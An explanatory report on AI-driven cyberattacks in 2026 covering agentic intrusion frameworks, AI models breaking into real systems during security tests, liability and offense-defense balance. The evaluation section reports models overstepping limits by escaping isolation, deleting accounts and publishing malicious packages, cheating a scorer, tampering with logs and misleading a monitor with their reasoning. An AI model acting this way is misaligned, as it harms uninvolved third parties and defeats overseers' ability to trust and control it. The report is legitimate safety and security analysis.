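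CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) describes an early campaign that stole data from South Korean financial institutions, but doesn't identify the attacker. Two later campaigns were much larger, and investigators attribute them to groups linked to China. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) describes one by a group it calls Storm-0940, and CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes the other.

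| | Storm-0940 | Vapor Panda |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Microsoft, 21 October | CrowdStrike, 29 October |
| Start | September 2026 | 17 October 2026 |
| Targets | More than 2,250 cloud tenants | More than 200 organisations in 11 days |
| Known successes | "Many organizations", but a minority of targets | Nine confirmed |

### Storm-0940

Kapko (2026) reports in *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* that Storm-0940's agents tried to log in to cloud tenants 2,900 times a minute. A cloud tenant is one organisation's private area within a shared service such as Microsoft 365.

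The number isn't good evidence of what AI added, because simple scripts could try passwords at that speed long before language models existed. The group's actions after a successful login are more informative. It compromised ConnectWise, a company whose software other firms use to manage their computers, and took over the identities that ConnectWise's applications use to log in. Those identities gave the group access to ConnectWise's customers. This was a supply-chain attack like the one on LiteLLM, except that the attackers abused a supplier's access instead of tampering with its product.

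In several cases, the group went from first targeting an organisation to holding privileged access in under three hours. Microsoft also conceded that most of the targeting failed, according to *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026), so the three-hour figure describes the group's quick successes rather than a typical attack. That speed is still a serious problem for defenders, because a company that reviews its alerts every morning could lose control of its cloud account overnight.

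### Vapor Panda

More is known about how Vapor Panda worked because the group mistakenly left the server that controlled its agents intermittently open to outsiders. CrowdStrike recovered tools, lists of targets and transcripts of the agents' activity. Transcripts are unusually good evidence because they record what the agents did, not just what reached the victim. However, Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) notes that CrowdStrike cited no confirmation from a victim or a government.

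The group was after government secrets. It broke deeply into the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries, probably compromised a third, and got into an interior ministry in the Middle East. One batch of work covered 19 American organisations in fields such as semiconductors, defence and nuclear energy. CrowdStrike thinks that Vapor Panda wanted ARTEX so it could gain more footholds in less time, and that its mission hadn't changed, according to KIberblick's *ARTEX* (2026).

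*ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) describes one person directing a hierarchy of agents that ran mainly on a DeepSeek model. The agents shared what they learned, changed course when something blocked them, and avoided machines with security software that watches for intruders. In one intrusion, planning alone used about 1.4 billion input tokens, 14 times the budget that AISI allows a model for a whole attack on The Last Ones. Those tokens cost about $17 if the price was similar to AISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

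Reports disagree about how many targets the group compromised. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) says that CrowdStrike confirmed activity following break-ins at nine organisations, and KIberblick gives the same number. It adds that at least 12 more faced password guessing and scans for login details. But the headline of Kapko's *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (2026) says the group compromised 140 targets.

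Nine successes among 200 targets would be a rate of less than 5%, while 140 would be about 70%. Nine is the safer figure for confirmed break-ins, though it is a minimum. Even a 5% success rate would be useful to a spy agency if each attempt costs a few dollars and one person can supervise them all.

### Other groups and other frameworks

Riley reports that an intruder used Cairn, another framework in which several agents work together, against the American aerospace sector. Between late August and early October, a different group ran its own version of PentAGI to look for weaknesses in a wide range of organisations in Asia. In both cases, the framework automated particular steps of the work. According to Greig (2026), in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, Amazon has reported that Chinese hackers used Cairn while breaking into several Asian universities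 and may have discovered a zero-day with it.

The FBI, quoted by Greig, says that ARTEX lets people "with minimal technical expertise" attack many targets at once. RAND's experiment with Claude Code makes this plausible, but the best-documented ARTEX campaigns are weak evidence that beginners can do it, because Storm-0940 and Vapor Panda have both been active since 2021 and are not beginners. If an amateur used ARTEX against a small business such as a dentist's office, the attack might never appear in a report by Microsoft or CrowdStrike.

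### exploit_agent

The system that Google calls exploit_agent uses patches, which show attackers where the flaws were. Specialists call a flaw that is already public an n-day, after the number of days since its disclosure.

*Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that the attackers' tool, exploit_agent, uses several AI agents to watch widely used web software for new patches. When a patch appears, the agents infer what flaw it repaired, write an exploit and run it against sites that may still have the flaw. Finding the flaw by comparing the program before and after the patch used to take a skilled person hours or days. Some of the models came from leading AI companies, and others ran on the attackers' own machines.

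Google's analysts found the system on a server that its operators had left exposed. The same server held data from victims, mostly French websites in media, entertainment and education. It also held scripts for exploring a victim's network, guessing passwords and installing webshells, which are small programs that let an intruder send commands to a web server. One script deleted the webshells of rival attackers.

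The attribution to Russian speakers is based on comments in the code. One is an instruction for whoever sets up the system to enter the access keys in the configuration file, not in the chat. A comment can reveal a programmer's language, but it is little evidence of who ran the attacks or whether a government was involved. Google did not name a group or a state.

The evidence for autonomy is better, because the analysts had the system itself and data taken from its victims. But the headlines are broader than what Google's analysts said. Otto reports that they believe AI ran the whole attack with no person involved, but the words he quotes from their report cover only "vulnerability discovery and exploitation". In Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026), Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at Google, likewise described AI finding the flaw, writing the exploit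 and using it to gain access. In ATT&CK terms, these steps go as far as initial access and execution. It is less clear whether agents or people ran the scripts for the later stages.

Someone built the system, supplied the keys and presumably chose to aim it at French sites. "No human in the loop" means that, once the system was running, nobody had to approve an exploit before it was used. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, put it more cautiously, telling Information Age that the system was set up to go from a published fix to an "attempted break-in" without a person steering each step.

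With that qualification, exploit_agent is a real change. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report* reported no known attack that AI had carried out alone from start to finish, and Google knew of none in early September. Google Threat Intelligence Group now had a working example of AI carrying out the part of an attack that once required the most skill. Neither Otto nor Riley reports how many sites exploit_agent broke into, so the finding shows that an unattended system can succeed, but not how often.

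Running these frameworks without supervision also has a drawback for the attacker. Riley reports that they leave a noisy trail, which for now makes them easier to detect. Being detected matters less to someone who breaks into hundreds of poorly defended websites than to a spy who wants to stay in a ministry's network for a year.

### Do people still direct these attacks?

On 5 December, less than three weeks after Google's report, the FBI warned of a shift towards "largely automated cyberattacks". The Hacker News reported the warning and added its own comment that "human attackers still direct them". That comment fits what investigators have published about ARTEX. In the documented campaigns, people chose the targets and supervised the agents.

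The FBI's notice and Google's finding concern different cases, so they don't contradict each other. The notice covers campaigns using ARTEX and similar frameworks, which have hit governments, police forces and critical infrastructure around the world since at least October. Google's finding covers one system, on one server, that targeted French websites. CISA doesn't include exploit_agent among the frameworks it names. People were behind the ARTEX campaigns, while the system Google found ran unattended. That one case doesn't show that most AI-enabled attacks are now unattended.

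The difference probably has as much to do with the attackers' aims as with their technology. A system like exploit_agent can target any site that still has the flaw, so a program can choose victims by checking a version number. A group that spies on foreign ministries has to decide which ministry matters this month and which documents are worth reading. It also has more to lose if an agent makes a mistake that draws attention. Such a group might keep a person in charge even if its agents could manage without one.

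The campaign against users of PaperCut's printer-management software lies somewhere between these cases. Attackers had already exploited two flaws in the software as zero-days in late August. Four days after the flaws became public, this separate campaign used them against hundreds of organisations. Riley reports that the security company GreyNoise believes theZero-day campaign's successors built their exploits with language models, and found that in one case the intruder gained control of the victim's whole Windows network within minutes. Models also tested the flaws and compiled the lists of targets, according to Information Age. The speed suggests that nobody was approving each step, but it doesn't show how many decisions people made beforehand.

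### What the US government has not disclosed

CISA says that by November 2026 it had "observed and responded to numerous incidents" involving these frameworks in the United States. The victims included federal civilian agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. Its alert doesn't give the number of incidents, or how many were break-ins and how many were failed attempts. When Greig asked how many federal agencies had suffered breaches, a spokesperson declined to give a number. The FBI's notice of 5 December gives no count either and names no victims.

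If CISA counts every organisation that an agent probed, its "numerous incidents" might include only a few successful attacks. In Vapor Panda's campaign, there were more than 20 targets for every confirmed break-in. But CISA said it responded to the incidents, which suggests that at least some went beyond a failed login.

The government may have good reasons for its silence. Attackers would learn from a list of compromised agencies which of their intrusions the government had noticed, and an agency may not know for weeks whether a burst of suspicious logins led to anything. But without a count, nobody outside the government can tell whether these attacks are becoming more common or whether CISA's advice is working.

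Greig lists recent breaches at the departments of Defense, Treasury, Transportation, Justice and Agriculture, the CIA and the FBI, but CISA's alert doesn't connect any of them to an AI framework. Some may turn out to involve one. However, large organisations were regularly losing data before these tools existed, and early guesses about attackers' AI can go beyond the evidence, as one did after the Binance theft.

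Greig also reports that companies that investigate intrusions told Reuters they had seen 30% to 100% more breaches over the past month than a year earlier. These figures are the closest thing to a public measure of the whole problem. The timing of the increase fits the spread of ARTEX, but a company's caseload also rises when worried customers look harder for intruders, and the figures don't separate attacks that used AI from those that didn't.

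## Can an AI system break into real systems without a malicious user?

Yes. During security tests in 2026, models from four companies broke into third parties' computers that nobody had told them to attack. Some reached the internet through a mistake in the test set-up, while others bypassed the controls meant to isolate them.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three cases in July, and Anthropic added a fourth in its September assessment. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a fifth, whose victim was Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

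| Models | Task | Effect outside the test | Company's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Find a flag on a machine that the model accidentally cut off | Took administrator access to an outsider's machine and read one person's details | Least worrying of the four Claude cases, because the model tried to quit |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Find a user's name in a fictional company's chat app | Copied user data from a real company with nearly the same name, and deleted an account | The model knew the target was real but didn't check that it had permission |
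| Anthropic research model | Find a flag on a machine that shut down partway through | Broke into one company's systems | The model misread the evidence, then stopped when it recognised a real company |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Break into a fictional company | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used a password from one to open a security company's database | The most serious misbehaviour of the four |
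| OpenAI research model, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Write exploits for ExploitGym, a very hard test | Ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and took some private data | A "warning shot": agents cheated on tasks they couldn't solve |

Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN in August and The Indian Express in September. The Indian Express reported that Google's case involved three companies.

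### How the cases came to light

Hugging Face detected the intrusion without help. In mid-July it announced that an autonomous AI agent system had broken in, but it didn't know which model was behind the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). It couldn't rule out that a criminal was responsible. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised that its own models had caused the breach, at least a week after the incident began, The Decoder reports. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

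That disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, and it found the first three cases within two days. Neither of the two victims it had contacted by the end of July had noticed anything. The review missed the Opus 4.6 case from January, which Anthropic found in August while gathering transcripts for METR to examine. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. A developer that hasn't searched its records this thoroughly has little basis for saying that its models have never done the same.

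### Explaining away the evidence

In July, Anthropic thought its cases were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't behave as its developers intend. The prompts had told the models that they had no internet access, so it seemed natural for them to mistake real systems for part of the exercise. Anthropic withdrew this diagnosis in September because it had relied too much on the models' written reasoning, which it now believes was biased towards conclusions that let them continue.

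The evidence is clearest for Mythos 5. The model needed an account to publish its package and spent most of the session trying to get one, even looking for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. It wrote that the registration page "smells like the REAL internet" and that uploading the package there would not be okay. One step later, it was fairly confident that the internet was simulated. When security companies' scanners installed the package, the model took them for scripted actors.

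Anthropic's researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the run, one at a time. The copies classified 79% of the pieces as coming from real systems, whereas the original model had clearly done so for only 1%. The comparison is a little unfair, because the researchers asked the copies directly and the original often didn't address the question. But in 72% of cases the original had described the evidence as part of the simulation, so inattention explains only some of the gap.

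The researchers also edited what the model had been shown and restarted it from chosen points in the transcript. In replays that began just before it committed to its plan, stronger signs that the internet was real raised the share in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It went ahead about 45% of the time with or without the stronger signs. When told outright that the host was live on the public internet, the model did not publish the package by that route, but in 22% of replays it then looked for a simulated way to do so.

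Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. In replays, adding a record of the company's years in business made almost no difference. A notice forbidding access reduced the share of replays in which the model engaged with the company's site from about 69% to 23%, and a firmer message from the operator reduced it to zero. Better recognition of real systems might therefore have helped Mythos 5 but not Opus 4.7.

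The research model's decision to stop, which looked encouraging in July, may have been luck. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten steps only 5.5% of the time.

### Did the models hide what they were doing?

In its four cases, Anthropic saw no attempt at concealment, no coordination between agents and no sign of goals beyond the assigned task. It is less certain that the models were candid. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27% of its answers when researchers described the question as private, and in 13% otherwise. Tools for reading a model's internal activity gave weak hints of doubts that the model hadn't written down, but Anthropic considers those results inconclusive.

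A model can also mislead its overseers without hiding anything. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

OpenAI's agents behaved worse in this respect. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the case together. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents worked together for days to trick the test's scorer into accepting cheats, and that some tried to tamper with logs.

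### Faulty tests, recklessness or harmful aims?

In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, McKerchar calls the OpenAI breach "more of a containment story than an attacker story". Anthropic likewise believes that none of its cases would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. The test prompts also failed to specify which systems were out of bounds, and the early version of Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times, but the command for ending the task didn't work.

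But a faulty test doesn't explain why some models behave much worse than others in the same situation. Anthropic built simulated puzzles that couldn't be solved within the permitted systems. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 12% for Sonnet 5. In a separate case that AISI reported in August, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after AISI had given it internet access on purpose, not by accident, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

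Reckless pursuit of the task fits the evidence better than a desire to break into strangers' computers. When Anthropic changed the research model's instructions so that it could abandon a broken task without penalty, the model did so in every replay within four turns of finding its target gone. A model that wanted to break in would have had no reason to stop. OpenAI's agents also got into trouble mostly when they were stuck. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the breach.

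Training may have encouraged this persistence. OpenAI found that its agents increasingly probed their surroundings for hidden files and scoring code during one training run, and that the training rewarded them for it. Anthropic has experimental evidence of a similar link. A version of Opus 4.8 that it trained to be more willing to cheat on tasks attacked a simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while none of the eight production models did. Anthropic also regrets dropping some exercises from Mythos 5's training that rewarded a model for accepting failure.

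If the models had harmful aims of their own, they would probably keep attacking even when it no longer helped with the task. OpenAI's agents seem to have done this, since most already had the correct flag while the attack on Hugging Face continued. But their messages suggest they continued because they believed, wrongly, that the scorer also checked how they had found the flag. Some agents also stopped working on their own tasks and collected passwords and access for the group. That is harder to explain as simple persistence, though OpenAI still identifies cheating on the test as a primary cause.

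These interpretations depend heavily on what the models wrote, which Anthropic has already learned not to take at face value. Changing the situation and watching what the model does would be more informative. If the model stops an intrusion once it has the answer or a way to quit, it was probably pursuing the task. If it continues after it has both, and despite a clear prohibition, harmful aims become much more plausible.

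In Anthropic's simulated puzzles, the models did severe harm only when they had correctly described at least part of their surroundings as fake. They might behave differently in a setting they accepted as real, which limits what simulations can show about the risk to real systems.

Outsiders have also had limited time to check the companies' accounts. Wijk and colleagues based their report on six days at OpenAI's offices. METR has also agreed to investigate Anthropic's cases for an initial eight weeks.

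### Who is liable when nobody intended a break-in?

Computer crime law usually depends on what a person intended or knew. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Britain's Computer Misuse Act requires that the person knows the access is unauthorised. The testers at Anthropic and OpenAI intended their models to attack practice targets, and a model can't be a defendant. A prosecutor would probably have to show that someone knew a model was inside a stranger's system and let it continue.

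A civil case can depend on whether the company took enough care. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the suit mainly accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards, and of making deceptive promises about safety. Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices at issue.

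Neither accusation requires anyone at OpenAI to have wanted the break-in. But what the company knew about the risk matters a great deal, and Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI's own account gives this claim some support. In late May, about six weeks before the breach, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. The managers who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know about the messages, and testing resumed. A court may not accept their lack of knowledge as an excuse.

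OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single the company out for a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. Pusateri also pointed to the technical and independent reports on the breach and to stronger safeguards. The objection has some merit, given the cases at Anthropic, Meta and Google. But if the laboratories had identified the problem before July, that would help Bonta argue that OpenAI should have foreseen the breach. Bonta also cites OpenAI's later reports that agents inside the company could disable monitoring, and other developers may conclude from this that it is safer to publish less.

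In Anthropic's cases, a court might also have to divide the blame between Anthropic and Irregular, the security company that built the test environments. The two companies had misunderstood each other about internet access. Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes as if it were solely responsible, which isn't the same as accepting legal liability.

### The European Union's exemption for research

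The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce the risks those models pose, whether or not anyone intends harm. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the European Commission's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information in October, after judging that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient.

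The Commission is preparing formal investigations that could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report of 4 December (summarised in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Fines could reach 3% of a company's yearly sales. The Commission said it had so far "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

The main legal obstacle is the Act's exemption for research, which some lawyers argue covers the companies' internal tests. Their argument looks strongest for the OpenAI model that did most of the damage, because the company never intended to release it. Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

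If the lawyers are right, the Act would offer the least protection when developers run their most capable models without the usual safeguards. A research exemption is easier to justify when the risks stay inside the laboratory, which they didn't at Hugging Face. That is a good reason to read the exemption narrowly, but the Commission would still have to persuade a court that the wording allows it.

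## Does AI help attackers more than defenders?

For now, AI probably helps attackers more than it helps organisations that are slow to repair their systems. Companies that write, fix and distribute their own software have also gained a lot from AI, and could eventually gain more than attackers do. AI has made finding flaws much faster than repairing them, and whether attackers or defenders benefit more depends largely on how long that lasts.

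### Has total harm risen?

Attackers exploited more flaws in 2026 than in 2025. It is harder to establish whether they also did more damage.

Google Threat Intelligence Group counted 100 zero-days that attackers used in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, or about 8 a month in 2025. From January to August 2026, the count averaged 11 a month (Woollacott, 2026, *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*), with 22 in August alone (Markovic, 2026, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*).

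The average of 11 zero-days a month includes about 22 in August. The other seven months averaged about 9.4, slightly more than in 2023, when models were far weaker. August accounts for more than half of the increase over 2025. A month with 22 or more would happen about once in 3,000 months if zero-days turned up independently at 9.4 a month, but they come in clusters. One attack often needs several flaws, and an investigator who uncovers one attack may find others.

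A broader count includes n-days, the flaws that attackers exploit only after disclosure. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published in September, covers both kinds. It counted 127 exploited flaws in all of 2025 and 141 in the first eight months of 2026. The monthly averages below follow from the figures in Woollacott's article and in Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*:

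| Flaws exploited per month | 2025 | January–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10.6 | 17.6 |
| Rated high-risk by Google | 2.3 | 9.4 |
| Rated lower | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 |
| N-days (all minus zero-days) | 2.6 | 6.6 |

All of the growth was in high-risk flaws, which attackers can usually exploit reliably and on a wide scale. Attackers probably did exploit more of these flaws. If Google had simply become better at noticing exploitation, its count of lesser flaws should have risen too, but it didn't change. Google may have improved mainly at spotting attacks on serious flaws, but that alone is unlikely to explain a fourfold increase.

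Google's researchers attribute the growth in exploited flaws to attackers who quickly turn known flaws (n-days) into exploits, "rather than a flood of new zero-days" (quoted in Greig, 2026, *Google*). Exploited n-days grew faster, but zero-days still accounted for about three of the seven additional flaws exploited each month.

The study gives only weak evidence that AI caused the increase. Google's researchers say it is "possible" that attackers find it easier to use AI on published patches than to look for new flaws. Attackers also had more flaws to choose from, because monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, and high-risk disclosures rose from 131 to 350. Defenders' AI tools found some of these flaws, but nobody knows how many because vulnerability records have no standard label for AI discoveries. Attackers exploited only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026,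 so the doubling of disclosures is a poor measure of danger.

None of these counts measures harm, since one exploited flaw might disrupt a single company for an afternoon and another might disrupt a thousand hospitals for a month. Ransom payments are a better measure, and they don't depend much on detection, because attackers reveal the attack when they demand a ransom. In 2025 the number of victims that ransomware gangs claimed rose by about half, while total payments fell by about 8%, to roughly $820 million, according to the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis. Attacks can apparently increase without bringing attackers more money, although a victim who refuses to pay may still lose weeks of work.

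Cyber insurance prices showed no sign of a crisis either. The broker Marsh reported that they fell during 2025, though competition between insurers can lower prices even when claims rise.

Full-year totals won't appear until 2027, and one theft could make 2026 look like a disastrous year for AI-enabled crime. The Binance theft took about $6.34 billion, more than a third of the $16.6 billion in losses that people reported to the FBI's internet crime centre in 2024, but nobody has shown that the attackers needed AI of their own. The rise in breaches that investigators described to Reuters in the autumn is more worrying because it involves many victims, though its causes are unclear.

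### The claim that AI drives 80% of ransomware

In a 2025 working paper, researchers at MIT Sloan and the company Safe Security attributed 80.83% of about 2,800 ransomware incidents to attackers who used AI. Articles soon shortened this to the claim that AI drives 80% of ransomware attacks.

The two statements mean different things. If a gang asks a chatbot to correct the spelling in one ransom note, a count of attacks by gangs that use AI would include every attack the gang made that year, even if AI played no part in any of the break-ins.

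The paper's evidence that the gangs used AI was also poor. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont pointed out that it described almost every major ransomware group as using AI without giving evidence, and that it included Emotet, malware that long predates chatbots. MIT withdrew the paper. Safe Security sells cyber-risk products, so it had an interest in a frightening result.

There is no reliable figure for the share of attacks that use AI. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026), a report by a British security company, acknowledges that AI help is often invisible in the data an attack leaves behind. Its analysts could study one attacker's use of AI closely only because the attacker left the development software on a machine they could examine. They think, plausibly, that the true share of AI-assisted attacks is higher than any security company can prove.

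### Familiar attacks at a higher speed

Sophos, like CISA, concluded that AI changes the speed and scale of intrusions more than the methods. The company drew on its own investigations and on data from more than 625,000 customers. Attackers still have to find a way in, move between machines and get the data out.

Sophos recovered software from an attacker who had used about a dozen AI agents to develop malware that security products would miss. The agents read published research, tested the techniques on virtual machines running Sophos' and CrowdStrike's products, and revised whatever was detected. They produced nearly 80 modules. According to Sophos, this reduced weeks of work to days, and the attacker later stole data and deployed ransomware. In their notes, the agents reported almost complete success against the security products, but Sophos' analysts say the evidence didn't fully support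 this.

In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey (2026) write that AI "does not yet create access where cyber-hygiene is sound", because known campaigns had relied on unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services. They wrote this in August, and their claim is weaker now that the Astra models have broken into AISI's hardened Zero Energy network. A mistake in that network's router helped the models, but most companies' networks have mistakes too.

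### The exposure window

A simple model shows why speed matters even if the methods stay the same. A vendor releases a patch, which tells attackers where the flaw was. Let P be the number of days an organisation takes to install the patch, and X the number of days attackers take to produce a working exploit. The organisation is exposed for

E = max(0, P − X) days.

Suppose AI makes exploits available on day 1 instead of day 5. An organisation that patches in 30 days is then exposed for 29 days instead of 25, and one that patches in 5 days is exposed for 4 days instead of 0. An organisation that patches within a day is still not exposed.

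Both of the exposed organisations are vulnerable for four more days, but this hurts the prompt one more because its speed used to protect it completely. The slow one was already vulnerable for most of the month.

The risk of a break-in also depends on how many attackers try. Say that an exposed organisation has a chance q of a successful attack each day. If the days are independent, its chance of at least one break-in is 1 − (1 − q)^E. The values of q here are only for illustration:

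| | Patches in 30 days | Patches in 5 days |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit on day 5, q = 2% | 40% | 0% |
| Exploit on day 1, q = 2% | 44% | 8% |
| Exploit on day 1, q = 6% | 83% | 22% |

Faster exploits alone raise the prompt organisation's risk by about 8 percentage points, compared with 5 for the slow one. If AI agents also make attacks three times as common, the slow organisation is affected more: its risk rises by another 39 points, compared with 14 for the prompt one. CISA has seen attackers move faster and hit more targets, so slow organisations probably face the larger increase in risk overall.

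Attackers already exploit some flaws within a day or two of a public disclosure or demonstration. Sophos cites a flaw in Ivanti Sentry, a gateway for mobile devices, that attackers used within 24 hours of someone publishing a working demonstration. Attackers exploited a flaw in LiteLLM within 36 hours of its disclosure. In June 2026 CISA gave US federal agencies three days to patch the most dangerous flaws, citing AI as one reason for the short deadline. If an exploit arrives after one day, an agency that takes all three days to patch is exposed for the remaining two.

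These are among the fastest cases. For most flaws, no exploit ever appears, so an organisation that never patches them has no exposed days. Organisations therefore don't need to treat every patch as an emergency. Vendors and researchers disclosed almost 350 flaws a day in August, of which only about 11 were high-risk, and any one company uses only some of the affected products.

Large numbers of fake exploits make it harder for security teams to choose which flaws to fix first. Markovic reports that Google warns about exploits written by language models "that are claimed to work but don't". A team that rushes to deal with one has less time for a flaw that attackers are actually using.

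### Where the model breaks down

For a zero-day, X is negative because the exploit comes before the patch. If attackers start 20 days before the vendor releases a patch, an organisation that installs it in 5 days is exposed for 25 days, and one that takes 30 days is exposed for 50. Faster patching halves the exposure here, but it can't remove the first 20 days, when the organisation depends on other protections, such as a divided network or someone noticing the intruder.

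Some systems never get a patch. The maker of an old hospital scanner may have gone out of business, and a factory may be unable to stop a machine to update it. Such a system stays exposed until its owner replaces it or cuts it off from the network. Getting an exploit four days earlier makes little difference when a scanner has been vulnerable for six years. AI agents change more by making it inexpensive to search for such machines, including ones that no human attacker would have bothered with.

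The model also leaves out break-ins that don't need a software flaw. Sophos cites figures from Google's Mandiant division that attackers got in through voice phishing (deceiving someone by phone) in 11% of intrusions and through email phishing in 6%. A software patch can't stop an employee from reading a login code to a caller, and AI can make the caller sound like a colleague.

### The case for defenders

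The makers of a program can search it for flaws before anyone else sees it. Once they repair a flaw, attackers can no longer use it on machines that install the update. The makers also have the source code, the tests and access to the people who wrote the program, while an attacker may have only the finished product.

Several projects have shown that AI can find and fix software flaws. In 2025, Google's Big Sleep found a flaw in the SQLite database that, according to Google, only attackers had known about. The developers fixed it before the attackers could use it. Another Google agent, CodeMender, both finds flaws and writes fixes for them. In its first six months, it contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects, after people had checked them.

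DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a two-year contest called the AI Cyber Challenge for systems that find and repair flaws without human help. In the final, in August 2025, the systems found 54 of the 70 flaws that the organisers had planted and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. Each task cost about $152 on average. Planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones, but the 18 discoveries suggest that the systems can find both.

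In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected companies and open-source organisations but not to the general public. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Anthropic reported that the model had found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser.

The strongest evidence that AI helps defenders comes from Google's Chrome browser. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Google* (2026), the two versions released in June 2026 fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the 1,036 fixed in the previous 23 versions combined. The average rose from about 45 per version to 536. According to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026), the company used its Gemini models to find the bugs, sort them by importance and help write the patches.

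Most of those bugs would never have led to an attack, so a twelvefold increase in repairs doesn't make Chrome twelve times safer. Google also controls nearly every step between finding a bug and fixing it on a user's computer, which few other defenders do. Chrome downloads its own updates, and the user usually only has to restart it.

When a defender lacks that control, even a useful discovery can help attackers for a while. An AI research agent called Hacktron found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust, software that companies use for remote support. One group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more followed within a week. Customers who installed the patch at once were safer than before the discovery, but those who waited were probably in more danger than if nobody had found the flaw that year.

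### The case for attackers

An attacker needs only one way in, and AI has made failed attempts very cheap. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) describes a hacker whose agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites, starting in late September. They succeeded at about 100 companies, including the tractor maker Deere. The hacker spent about $5,000 on AI models, or roughly $4 per website targeted and $50 per break-in.

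At $4 an attempt, a success rate of 8% works out to $50 per successful attack. That is very profitable if even a few of the victims have something worth stealing or will pay a ransom, though the same success rate would discourage a person who had to spend a day on each target. The $50 doesn't include the hacker's own time or the work of selling what the agents stole, which AI may not have made much cheaper.

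Defenders have to pay to fix flaws in their software whether or not anyone attacks it. They also have to test each fix, because a patch that shuts down a hospital's booking system does much the same harm as an attack. An attacker's exploit can fail on half of its targets, or crash some of them, and still be worth using.

Attackers may need only one success to get into a network, but they must then avoid detection at every step. If an intruder has eight steps left and each has a 10% chance of setting off an alarm, the chance of finishing unnoticed is only 43% (0.9^8). The defender needs to catch only one of those steps. AI can help with this, as Sophos says reasoning models can cut some investigations from hours to minutes. Attackers' current AI frameworks are also easy to detect. But an alarm protects a company only if someone responds before the intruder finishes, and a small firm may have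 nobody watching at night.

### What happens when both sides search harder

The balance may change as AI improves, even if both sides always have equally good tools. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe modelled ground invasions and cyberattacks that exploit software flaws. They found that more investment by both sides tends to favour the attacker at first and the defender once investment is high enough, a pattern they called offensive-then-defensive scaling.

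A simplified version of their argument shows why. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each have a chance p of finding any one of them. The defender repairs every flaw it finds. The attacker can use only those that it finds and the defender misses, so it has on average

100 × p × (1 − p) usable flaws.

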